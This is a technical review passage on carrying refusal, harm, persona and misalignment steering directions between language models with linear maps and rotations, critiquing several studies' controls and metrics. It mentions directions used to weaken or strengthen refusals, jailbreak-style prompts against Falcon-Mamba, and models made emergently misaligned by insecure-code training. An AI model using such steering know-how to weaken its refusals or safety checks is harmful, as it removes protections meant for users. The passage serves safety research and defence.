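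Armstrong and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the explanation that Gemma represents refusal in a way no simple map can match. They used a ridge map to carry refusal directions into the same Gemma-2-9B, and after they added harmful and harmless prompts to the fitting data, every target recovered at least 97% of its native effect. Kim and Han's anchors did include safety prompts, since 80 of the 300 came from safety benchmarks.

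The prompts that define the behaviours may explain some of the negative similarities. For the factual direction, Kim and Han contrasted exam questions with opinion-survey questions, which differ in both format and content. Gemma could be responding to a different one of these than other models do. This is less plausible for refusal, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from the same benchmark.

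The choice of layers probably affected the results. When Kim and Han used the layer five eighths of the way through each model, average accuracy across the five families rose from 0.70 to 0.74, and the spread between families fell from 0.27 to 0.18. Gemma's layer was the same in both comparisons, so its low score seems to depend partly on which layers the source directions came from. Gemma still differed from the other families in Kim and Han's comparison of different model sizes.

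The use of cosines offers another explanation, since stretching one coordinate changes them. Suppose a source has four anchors at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with harm along (1, 1) and politeness along (−1, 1). In the target, the first coordinate is 100 times larger:

| Direction | Cosines with the anchors in the source | Cosines in the target, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
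| Politeness | 0, −1, 1, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The similarity between the source's and target's harm lists is only 0.71, although a linear map could convert one model into the other exactly. The harm and politeness lists are unrelated in the source but almost exact opposites in the target, because there both depend almost entirely on the large coordinate. With many behaviours and a few very large coordinates, a classifier trained on other families could easily confuse one behaviour with another, as it did for Gemma.

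Converting the list back into a direction distorts it further. Even when the same model is both source and target, the procedure returns ÂᵀÂr instead of r, which exaggerates the directions in which the anchors vary most. A ridge map can correct for uneven stretching if the data used to fit it cover the relevant directions.

There is little direct evidence that Gemma's coordinates are stretched this unevenly. Sadeghi and Becker report a much larger average variance in Gemma 3 than in Llama, but an average cannot show whether a few coordinates account for the difference, and Kim and Han studied Gemma 2. The emotion study is at least compatible with this explanation. Xing and colleagues averaged emotion directions from three other models and used rotations to carry them into two sizes of Gemma 3, where the directions steered the model selectively. A rotation cannot undo stretching, but in computing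 the emotion directions, they had first removed the main directions of variation on neutral inputs, which together accounted for at least half the variance. That step would remove much of the influence of a few oversized coordinates. Repeating Kim and Han's comparison after giving every coordinate the same variance would test the explanation directly.

Steering strength is a separate problem in Gemma. Pinto found that refusal steering in chat reached half its full effect at a strength of about 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. Kim and Han's largest strength, 5, would have almost no effect at Gemma 3's scale, even with a perfect direction. Such a low strength could make a good transplant look like a failure, but it cannot explain the low similarities, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length.

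### Restoring safety in specialised models

Fine-tuning a chat model for a field such as coding or medicine can weaken its refusals, even when the training data are harmless. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) proposes CREST, which restores safety with a direction from a general-purpose guidance model, which can belong to any model family.

Earlier methods mixed the guidance model's next-token predictions into those of the specialised model, which could make the specialised model worse at its own task. When Gan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to guide Mathstral-7B, a maths model, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In 84.8% of the wrong outputs, the model wrote the correct answer but kept going and ended with a different number. Three other guidance models lowered accuracy only to about 76%, so the damage depended heavily on which guidance model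 was used.

CREST works on activations instead:

1. It fits a rotation between the guidance model and the specialised model at each layer.
2. It uses the specialised model's responses to safe and unsafe prompts to build a detector.
3. For each new request, the specialised model writes a short trial response, and the detector's score sets the steering strength.
4. CREST adds the guidance model's safety direction at selected layers for a limited number of tokens, then lets the specialised model continue unsteered.

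The detector is meant to prevent unnecessary steering on ordinary requests. CREST changes the specialised model's residual stream, and therefore the token probabilities computed from it, so Gan and colleagues go too far when they argue that it leaves those probabilities, including the probability of stopping, unmodified. CREST does avoid mixing in another model's stopping probabilities, and it steers only for a limited window, after which the specialised model continues without steering.

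Gan and colleagues report safety scores up to 22.2% better than those of competing methods. Safety improved in the code and maths models, where specialisation had weakened it, and stayed intact in the medical models, which were still well aligned. They also report that the models kept their specialised abilities. The 22.2% figure compares complete methods, so it does not isolate the carried direction's contribution. Applying a random direction with the same detector would help isolate it. So would applying a direction computed from the specialised model itself, which CREST already runs on safe and unsafe prompts. This second comparison would be especially useful because Gan and colleagues expect such a native direction to be unreliable after fine-tuning.

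### From language models to image generators

An image generator uses a text encoder to turn the user's prompt into activations, then draws a picture from them. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) carried safety directions from Llama, Mistral and Qwen language models into the text encoders of four image generators and one video generator.

Each direction was computed from 1,000 pairs of prompts that described nearly the same scene, one safely and one unsafely. In one pair, the unsafe prompt described a bloodied corpse and the safe prompt described a man lying still on a pavement. The maps, which included a rotation, a ridge map and a small neural network, were fitted only on harmless prompts and captions. The target model processed no unsafe prompts during the construction of the transplant.

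To set the strength, they compared the typical size of the two models' activations on the harmless prompts. If β is the target's median length divided by the source's, the carried direction is

v_B = β‖v_A‖ · Mv_A / ‖Mv_A‖

For example, if the median lengths are 50 in the source and 200 in the target, β is 4, and a source direction of length 6 has length 24 in the target. Poppi and colleagues then multiply the rescaled direction by an adjustable strength and add it to every token of the prompt. They can also carry a separate direction for each category of unsafe content.

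The carried directions reduced unsafe images about as well as directions computed in the target model from unsafe data, and they affected image quality similarly. Harmless fitting data worked better here than in Armstrong and colleagues' work on refusal, where a map fitted on ordinary questions recovered about half the native effect.

The difference may be due to what the directions represent. Poppi and colleagues' direction changes the description of a scene, such as by making it less bloody, and the generator still produces an image. Models are more likely to share concepts from pretraining, such as blood and violence, than a refusal policy from fine-tuning. The transfer also stays within text processing, and Qwen-Image, one of the four image generators, uses a Qwen language model as its encoder. Success with image prompts is therefore weaker evidence that a refusal direction will transfer.

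## When is a successful transfer evidence that the two models share a representation?

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, recovery of refusal rose from 54% to 102% when the data used to fit the map between the models included harmful and harmless prompts. One explanation is that the added prompts showed how the source's representation of harm corresponds to the target's. But these prompts are also enough to compute the target's own refusal direction, so the map might output that direction whatever the source represented. The transfer would then succeed even if the models shared no representation.

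### How a map can rebuild the target's own direction

Suppose researchers fit a linear map M on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and the source has 4,096 numbers per activation. Because there are fewer prompts than numbers, a map with a small ridge penalty can reproduce the target's activation for every fitting prompt. If x is the source's activation for a prompt and y the target's, both with their means subtracted, then Mx ≈ y. The source's refusal direction r_A is the mean of x over harmful prompts minus the mean over harmless ones. Since M is linear,

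M·r_A = (mean of Mx, harmful) − (mean of Mx, harmless)

≈ (mean of y, harmful) − (mean of y, harmless) = r_B

The carried direction is therefore almost exactly the target's own direction, r_B, and recovery will be close to 100%. The calculation does not depend on what the source's activations represent. They only have to differ enough between prompts to be linearly independent, a condition that an untrained network could meet. A larger penalty or many more prompts would make the match less exact, but the map could still depend heavily on the target's own data.

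More flexible maps make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a common way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers learn a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the value of one variable between two inputs, and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

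- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, an unrestricted map can itself perform the computation attributed to the network, by identifying the input from the activation, computing the algorithm's answer and selecting an activation that produces that answer.

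Sutter and colleagues tested small Pythia language models on naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. With a powerful non-linear map, they matched the 410-million-parameter model to an algorithm for this task almost perfectly both before training and throughout it, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

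That is a good reason to prefer linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues concede that they cannot justify the preference formally. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Testing on new inputs also helps, because one learned map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. The theorem concerns algorithms, not pairs of networks, but with a map between two networks we also have to ask how much of the result comes from the map itself.

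### What each control rules out

Researchers can check for this by repeating a transfer with a direction or a map that ought to fail.

| Control | What it means if the control works as well as the transplant |
|---|---|
| A random direction in the target | Any disturbance of that size changes the behaviour |
| A random source direction sent through the map | The map produces an effective direction from almost anything |
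| The same mapped direction, made perpendicular to the target's own | The behaviour also responds to other directions that the map produces |
| A map fitted on mismatched prompts | Pairing the two models' activations correctly adds nothing |

We can check whether the map rebuilt the target's direction by passing a random source direction through it, but not by using a random target direction, which never passes through the map. Suppose harm is the first coordinate in both models and topic is the second. In the source, both vary by ±1 over the fitting prompts, while in the target harm varies by ±10 and topic by ±1. The fitted map is then (x, y) → (10x, y). The source direction (0.1, 0.995) has a cosine of 0.1 with the source's harm direction, but the map converts it to (1, 0.995), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the target's harm direction.

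Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found the same leak in real models. Under their ridge maps, a random source direction could reach a cosine of 0.515 with the target's refusal direction. They therefore removed the part of the mapped random direction that lay along the target's refusal direction, which in the toy example leaves (0, 0.995). If the remainder has no effect, the behaviour depends on the target's refusal direction. But the removal also discards the evidence that the map can produce that direction from a random input, so this control cannot address the flexible-map objection. Reporting the effect both before and after the removal is more informative.

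Mismatched prompts are also a weaker control than they appear. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a ridge map on shuffled pairs, the cosine between the carried direction and the target's own fell from 0.95 to 0.17. But the drop depends on the kind of shuffle. If harmful prompts are paired only with other harmful prompts, and harmless with harmless, the averages in the derivation above do not change, and M·r_A stays close to r_B. The cosine should fall sharply only when the shuffle mixes the two kinds. A full shuffle therefore shows that the map must be fitted on pairs that match harmful activations with harmful ones, which is equally true of a map that merely rebuilds the target's direction. Shuffling within each kind would test whether matching individual prompts adds anything.

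### A transfer that failed its controls

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows that a transfer can look convincing before anyone runs the controls. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves on unrelated requests. Syed trained four chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Syed then computed each model's misalignment direction by subtracting the original model's mean activation from the trained model's, using final-layer activations over 115 prompts.

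Ridge maps carried each direction to the other three models, giving 12 ordered pairs of models. Syed subtracted the carried direction while the target answered the same 115 prompts, and counted the answers that contained code or referred to insecure programming ("code spillover"). The controls were a random direction, a perpendicular direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source, all with the same length as the carried direction. A control failed if it reduced code spillover by at least half as much as the carried direction did.

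Six pairs showed an effect:

| Source and target | Answers with spillover, before and after | Reduction | Reduction with the target's own direction | Failed controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 79 to 33 | 46 | 51 | All three |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 to 27 | 43 | 38 | Random, wrong source or layer |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 to 30 | 25 | 38 | Random, perpendicular |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 to 56 | 23 | 51 | All three |
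| Gemma to Ministral | 55 to 35 | 20 | 38 | All three |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 to 69 | 13 | 51 | All three |

In every pair, a random direction had at least half the effect of the transferred direction, even from Gemma to Qwen, where recovery alone would look excellent at 113% (43/38). Syed describes the controls as performing comparably and concludes that the transferred directions influence the target models but don't act specifically on misalignment.

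The models' own directions did much better against their controls. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and perpendicular directions changed the count by at most 2 answers out of 115. Gemma's result was less clear, because its random control failed with one seed and passed with three others.

This contrast suggests that the carried directions were too long. In Llama, a random direction as long as Llama's own direction changed at most 2 answers, but one as long as the direction carried from Qwen changed at least 23. Both were applied at the same layer of the same model, so length most likely explains the difference. Rescaling the carried directions to the length of the native ones would test this. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* sets the length from the target's own scale, which may be one reason its controls did so little.

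The choice of measure also matters, because almost any disruption can stop a model from writing code, but few will make it start. When Syed added each model's own misalignment direction to the original, untrained version, spillover rose from 4 answers to 14 in Qwen but did not rise in the other three models. Spillover is also an imprecise measure of misalignment, because 15 of the 115 prompts were in a coding category, where code may be an appropriate answer. The experiment therefore does not establish whether these models share a representation of misalignment, but it does show that a large effect is not enough to tell.

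### The rotation test

A stricter approach limits what the map can do. A linear map can send any set of linearly independent source vectors to any set of target vectors. A rotation can send one vector to any other of the same length, but it preserves the angles between vectors. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" are 30 degrees apart in the source and 80 degrees apart in the target. A linear map can match both words exactly, but a rotation that matches "dog" will miss "puppy" by at least 50 degrees.

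Carrying one direction onto its counterpart is weak evidence of a shared representation, even if the map between the models is a rotation. But if the rotation also carries many directions that were not used to fit it onto their counterparts, the two models must arrange those directions in similar ways.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* applies this test to vectors defined by their effect on output words. Let u be a word's readout vector, and let J be the average derivative of the final activation with respect to the activation at an earlier layer. The word's vector at that layer is

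v = Jᵀu

Adding a small change δ to the activation raises the word's score by roughly v·δ, so a change of a given size raises the score most when it points along v. The dot products between different words' vectors also predict side effects. For example, steering toward "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

Murphy and Brostow formed 56 ordered pairs from 17 language models in five families, matching models of similar size from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation with the Procrustes formula on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stems with the fitting words. They steered the target model toward each test word, once with the vector carried over from the other model and once with the target's own vector, and recorded how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. After subtracting the average change for each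 steered word and each affected word, they computed the rank correlation between the two patterns of change.

| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, after evening out each model's variance | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map (ridge) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on wrongly paired words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation's correlations are 92% as high as the linear map's at both depths. A simpler measure is how often steering made the intended word the most likely next token. In the middle layers, the rotation did this 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the linear map. The target's own vectors achieved 98.2%.

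The middle row of correlations shows that most of the linear map's advantage comes from evening out the variance, which uses only each model's own data. After that step, a rotation does nearly as well as the best linear map. The models therefore seem to differ mainly by a rotation and by how strongly each stretches its own axes.

This is much better evidence of shared structure than transferring a single refusal direction, because the rotation was not fitted on the test words and could not change the angles between them. The test also compares side effects, which a crude push toward the intended word would not reproduce.

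The result closest to a safety behaviour involves persona vectors, which steer a chat model toward character traits. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on the activations of 6,000 isolated words, excluding the trait words and their stems. They then used the rotations to transfer seven persona vectors between instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen. On average, the transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, with a confidence interval from 38% to 78%. The fitting data contained no examples of the traits, so the rotations could hardly have rebuilt the target's vectors from that data. But the transferred vectors were substantially weaker than the target's own, and the experiment did not test refusal.

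The main experiments were also limited to base models, which developers have not yet trained to be assistants, and to words that are a single token. The vectors describe average effects of small changes, so they may miss behaviour that depends strongly on context. The agreement is weaker between different kinds of network. When Murphy and Brostow rotated word vectors between language models and image classifiers trained without text, the rotated vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the target's own vectors. About two thirds of the increase in a class's score also appeared in closely related classes.

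### Why normalisation fixes a model's angles

A rotation test is meaningful only if the angles in each model's representation are not arbitrary. In a network without normalisation they are arbitrary, because stretching the representation changes the angles, and the next layer's weights can undo the stretch so that the network's output stays the same. Murphy and Brostow prove that the normalisation steps in the language models they study prevent this.

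The usual step, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its length, apart from a constant factor. Write this as n(h) = h/‖h‖. If someone replaces h with Mh, the next layer can compensate only if some fixed matrix T satisfies

n(Mh) = T·n(h) for every activation h

Let M double the first coordinate. The activation (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), which normalises back to (1, 0), and (0, 1) does not change. T must therefore map (1, 0) and (0, 1) to themselves, which makes it the identity. But the activation (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8), whereas its stretched version (6, 4) normalises to about (0.83, 0.55). No single T recovers the original normalised activation in all three cases, so the next layer cannot undo the stretch.

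The general proof follows the same idea. Writing out the condition gives

M⁻¹T·h = (‖h‖ / ‖Mh‖)·h

so the matrix M⁻¹T multiplies every vector by some number. A linear map can do this only if the number is the same for all vectors, which means that M changes every length by the same factor. M is then a rotation combined with uniform scaling. LayerNorm, a similar step that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, permits one further change, but that change does not affect the word vectors.

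This argument explains why the angles within each model are fixed, but not why two models would have the same angles. "Dog" and "puppy" could be 30 degrees apart in one normalised model and 80 degrees apart in another. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the angles match because the models are trained on the same world, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, but they do not test this conjecture.

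Training image classifiers with another operation in place of LayerNorm did not make rotations any worse relative to linear maps. However, this does not isolate the role of normalisation, because the replacement also rules out stretching.

### Harm detection across architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan applied the rotation test to models that process text differently. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. A state-space model has no attention and instead updates a running state with each token. They trained harm probes on two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and rotated them into Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model.

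Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording and structure, the probe carried into Falcon-Mamba and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both scored 1.00, while a probe limited to surface features scored 0.54. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts lowered the carried probe's score to 0.33. A probe trained on Llama also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and in Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design.

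Perfect scores make it hard to see differences, so they also fitted the probes and the rotation on seven of the eight categories of harm and tested on the eighth, leaving out each category in turn. On the hardest category, discrimination, the carried probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. Across the categories, the two probes' scores correlated at 0.99. The carried probe beat one carried by a shuffled rotation in all 16 tests, eight for each source.

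Bosco and Srinivasan argue that the map tracks the target's performance too closely to have only found the target's own harm direction. But a map that rebuilt the target's probe would make the same mistakes as that probe, so the flexible-map objection also predicts close tracking. Their claim that a rotation cannot synthesise a direction is too strong as well, because the fitting prompts differed in harm and a rotation can line up one main direction in each model even if it matches little else. The held-out categories do show that the two models separate harmful from harmless requests in a similar way. That is useful for monitoring, but it is a weaker finding than a shared arrangement of many concepts.

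A test with few labelled prompts gives better evidence that the source contributed something. Bosco and Srinivasan used 4 to 64 labelled prompts for the target, Falcon-Mamba, either to fit a map for Llama's harm direction or to compute a direction in Falcon-Mamba itself. They tested both directions on a category of harm that the labelled prompts had not included. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the mapped direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the one computed in Falcon-Mamba caught 62.8%. There would be little reason to expect this gain if the map had only rebuilt what the target's few prompts contained. Part of the gain could still come from the estimation method, since a fitted map may handle small samples better than a difference of means. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts came from categories that the labelled prompts had included.

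Transferred directions could also strengthen refusal. Among prompts written to get around Falcon-Mamba's refusals, the share that succeeded fell from 97.0% to 28.5% with a direction from Llama and to 29.5% with one from Mistral. The perpendicular random control did not have this effect. However, these directions were transferred with the flexible ridge map, not the rotation, so the result is still open to the objection. The same intervention helped little when the target was a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to applying the direction in the residual stream, because they got better results from directions measured in the attention layer's output before it joins the stream. They also report behavioural tests of the rotation in which they weakened refusals, and these support their view that the models share the representation.

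### Why other rotations failed

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, reached the opposite conclusion about rotations. Across 20 pairs of language models, their rotations predicted the target's activations worse than ridge maps fitted on shuffled data. They concluded that linear maps can align the models but rotations cannot. The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the outcome:

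| | *Thinking in Different Spaces* | *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* | Bosco and Srinivasan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rotation maps | Activations for whole questions | Word vectors | Activations for prompts, with coordinates standardised |
| Fitting data | About 570 factual questions, or a set of maths problems | 6,000 words | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| Score | Accuracy of predicted activations (R²) | Match between steering effects | Detection of harmful prompts |
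| Does the prediction's length affect the score? | Yes | No | No |

The score probably explains part of the disagreement. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse. Let c be the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and let k be the size of the predicted variation relative to the actual variation. Then

R² = 2kc − k²

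Ridge regression can shrink its predictions when the correlation c is weak. The best scale for the predictions is k = c, which gives R² = c², so R² is never negative. A rotation cannot change the scale, so if the two models have equal variance, k is 1 and R² = 2c − 1. With a correlation of 0.3, the shrunken prediction has an R² of 0.09 and the rotated one has an R² of −0.4, although the two predictions differ only in scale.

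On factual questions, the rotation scored −0.557 and the shuffled ridge map scored −0.274. This comparison favours the ridge map because only the ridge map could shrink its predictions. An unrelated rotation would score about −1 under the same assumptions, so −0.557 is compatible with a weak but real correspondence. A rotation fitted on shuffled questions would be a fairer baseline.

The small sample could make matters worse, because about 570 questions can determine a rotation in at most 570 dimensions, while the target models have roughly 1,500 to 3,000. A standard rotation maps the part of a new activation outside the fitted dimensions to arbitrary directions without shrinking it, whereas ridge regression shrinks that part toward zero. Murphy and Brostow had many more items for fitting, and their procedure drops any dimensions it could not match.

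The rotation's lack of a constant term may add a further error. Armstrong and colleagues scaled every activation to length one and attribute the rotation's failure partly to this lack, which suggests that they did not subtract the means first. If the mean activation has length 0.9, the average squared variation around it is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Misplacing the mean by a distance of 0.3 would then lower R² by 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

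Large coordinates are another possible cause of a poor match. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted rotations on raw activations, the refusal directions carried over from Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own. After they gave every coordinate the same variance, the cosine was 0.998. Scaling each activation to length one, as Armstrong and colleagues did, leaves large coordinates as dominant as before. But standardising rescales the coordinates, so the result supports a match up to rotation and rescaling, not rotation alone.

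None of these explanations is complete. Rotations fitted on word activations worked well for Murphy and Brostow, even though several of their models had very large coordinates. The correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the best linear map. Those activations were averages over many texts ending in the same word, which may have removed variation that differs between models. The rotation scored −1.290 on maths problems, but the simple formula, which assumes equal variation, cannot give a score below −1 unless the correlation is negative. An unrelated source that varied 14% more than the target would produce this score, and a misplaced mean could too. To separate these causes, researchers would need to fit rotations on the same centred activations with and without standardising, compare each with a shuffled rotation, and steer the target with the directions each rotation transfers.

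## What data must the map between two models have seen?

Researchers fit a map on one set of prompts and often use it to transfer a behaviour that appears on others. Two studies reached different results on how well this works. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* that one linear map between two chat models could transfer many concepts. Armstrong and colleagues found in *Thinking in Different Spaces* that maps fitted on verbal questions failed on arithmetic in all 20 pairs of models they tried.

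### One map for several concepts

Huang and colleagues tested eleven concepts on Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Seven, including refusal and sycophancy, came from a collection of two-option questions, and four, including happiness and fairness, from a collection with more varied texts. The team fitted a least-squares map on the texts for one concept and used it to carry the steering vector for another. By their count, steering failed to move the target model the intended way in 17 of 216 cases, compared with 4 of 216 when the map and the vector came from the same concept.

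Their table of results is less favourable. In 22 of its 108 comparisons for the swapped maps, the steered model did worse than the unsteered one, often by a small margin. The map did not cause all of these failures, since even the targets' own refusal vectors lowered the scores when another language model rated free-form answers for refusal.

The seven two-option concepts also had more in common than you would expect from their names. Every text was a question followed by one of two answers, and the vectors came from comparing activations at the last token, where the answer is. A map fitted on sycophancy questions was therefore fitted to much the same kind of activation as the refusal vector uses. Huang and colleagues also seem to have swapped maps only within each collection.

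The happiness texts came from the more varied collection, and the happiness vector lost more of its effect when the map was fitted on another concept's texts. Averaged over the six ordered pairs, steered answers scored 8.4 out of 10 for happiness with a map fitted on happiness texts and 6.3 with a map fitted on another concept's. Unsteered answers scored 5.0, so the maps fitted on other concepts kept about 40% of the gain. This comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues set the steering strength for these concepts by hand.

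### Maps that failed on a new subject

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues paired five source models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with four target models of 1 to 3.8 billion. They took verbal questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and arithmetic questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They fitted each ridge map on 200 questions of one kind and tested it on 100 new questions of each kind.

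| Map fitted on | Mean R², same kind | Mean R², other kind | Range, other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal questions | 0.34 | −3.83 | −8.17 to −1.81 |
| Arithmetic | 0.26 | −1.73 | −3.23 to −1.08 |

An R² of −3.83 means the squared error was 4.83 times that of always predicting the average arithmetic activation. The size of the failure depended on the target. Verbal maps into Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about −8 on arithmetic regardless of the source, while those into the other three targets averaged about −2.4.

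A very low R² is not enough to support Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that verbal and arithmetic reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. A map could track every difference between arithmetic questions perfectly but shift them all two standard deviations from their correct positions. Its R² would be 1 − 4 = −3, yet it would still carry a steering direction across correctly, because the constant error cancels.

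They also used the maps to correct wrong answers. On questions that the source answered correctly and the target did not, they blended the mapped source activation into the target's own:

h_new = (1 − α)·h_B + α·ĥ_B

Here ĥ_B is the mapped activation, rescaled to the length of h_B. Depending on the pair, this corrected 14.0% to 50.0% of such questions on TruthfulQA (mean 25.2%) and 8.5% to 43.3% on GSM8K (mean 25.5%). The correlation between a map's R² and its correction rate was −0.07. If that correlation was computed from the best fit for each pair, it is weak evidence about whether R² predicts correction, because those fits ranged only from 0.62 to 0.68.

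The correction rates are probably too high because Armstrong and colleagues report each one for the best of 128 settings (16 combinations of layers × 8 values of α), and they chose that setting on the same questions they report. Suppose any small disturbance had a 10% chance of correcting each of 60 questions. The best of 128 independent settings would then correct about 12 or 13 questions, or 20–22%. The real settings were not independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still be large.

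The study also reports no trial with a random activation or one from the wrong question, so we don't know how many answers an arbitrary change to the activations would have corrected. Results from Sadeghi and Becker suggest the number might not be small. They tested steering toward "unknown" on wrong answers to questions that the models had got right at least once when sampled again. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of these answers, while a random direction that disturbed neutral text equally corrected 6% to 9%.

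### Adding prompts from the behaviour's own region

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, the same three researchers and two colleagues fitted maps between 11 chat models, using nine sets of questions that included arithmetic, law and programming. Halfway through the models' layers, a map fitted on one set had an average R² of 0.48 on new questions from that set and −1.94 on the others. A single map fitted on all nine sets reached 0.47, but a map fitted on eight of them scored −0.62 on the ninth.

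The earlier failures therefore seem to come from applying a map to kinds of questions it was not fitted on. Verbal and arithmetic questions could still occupy separate subspaces, because one linear map can handle both if it is fitted on data from each. The amount of data matters too. R² fell to 0.27 when the map was fitted on 600 questions spread over the nine sets instead of 5,400.

Armstrong and colleagues then carried three tools across all 110 ordered pairs of these models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters:

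- **A refusal direction**, which they added to make the target refuse harmless prompts.
- **A correctness direction**, the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 labelled questions. It selects the candidate answer whose activation lies furthest along it.
- **A sentiment probe**, computed from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

Excluding targets whose own tool had too little effect reduced the refusal test to 100 pairs and 10 targets. No map used labels from the target. The table gives recovery in per cent, except for sentiment, where it gives accuracy. ARC is a set of science exam questions.

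| Map fitted on | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary questions and prompts for the task | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Prompts for the task only | 101 | 87 | 99 | 88.8 |
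| Control: random source direction, ordinary-question map | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |

The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. Most rows are averages over five random seeds, with new prompts and controls drawn for each, but the row for task prompts alone uses one seed. For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, separate from those used to define the direction.

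A much smaller set of 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough for refusal recovery to average 102%. Of 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80%, and the worst recovered 44%. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to programming while steering it with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed three jobs when the map was built from ordinary questions, but refused, as it did under its own refusal direction, when the map's data included task prompts.

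The 102% figure applies to one steering strength per target. Over the whole range of strengths, the direction recovered 95% of the native effect when the map carrying it had seen task prompts, compared with 67% when the map had seen only ordinary questions.

The ARC result shows that the map needs examples of the activations that the tool uses, and that covering the same topic is not enough. The ordinary questions in the fitting data already included 600 from ARC, yet the correctness direction recovered only 16% of its effect there (interval −23% to 46%). The direction reads activations for a question followed by a candidate answer, but the fitting data contained only questions. Adding unlabelled candidate answers for 200 questions from each of the two benchmarks raised recovery to 88%.

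Missing data may also be why some languages hardly transferred in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. The smaller Gemma's own Bulgarian vector worked on 31% of prompts, while the one transferred from the larger Gemma worked on 1%. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026), which moves weight changes between image models, reports worse results when the images used to fit the map are atypical or come from only a few classes.

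### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a short calculation. It is simplest with one prompt per row, the reverse of the earlier layout. Let X hold the source's activations for the fitting prompts and Y the target's, with means subtracted, and let X′ be the transpose of X. The ridge map is then

W = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′Y

Now assume that the two models correspond linearly, so that Y = XA plus random noise, for some fixed matrix A. Averaged over the noise, the map becomes

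W = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′X·A = SA, where S = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′X

Let δ be the source's tool, such as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If the same correspondence holds for the prompts that define the tool, the target's own version is δA on average. The carried version is δW = δSA. Using the fitted map is therefore like first replacing δ with δS and then converting it perfectly. The coverage score measures how much of the tool's length survives this replacement:

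c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

For example, suppose the source has two coordinates, and the fitting prompts vary a lot along the first but little along the second, so that X′X = diag(100, 1). With λ = 10, S multiplies the first coordinate by 100/110 = 0.909 and the second by 1/11 = 0.091. A tool δ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, becomes

δS = (0.545, 0.073), so c = √(0.545² + 0.073²) ≈ 0.55

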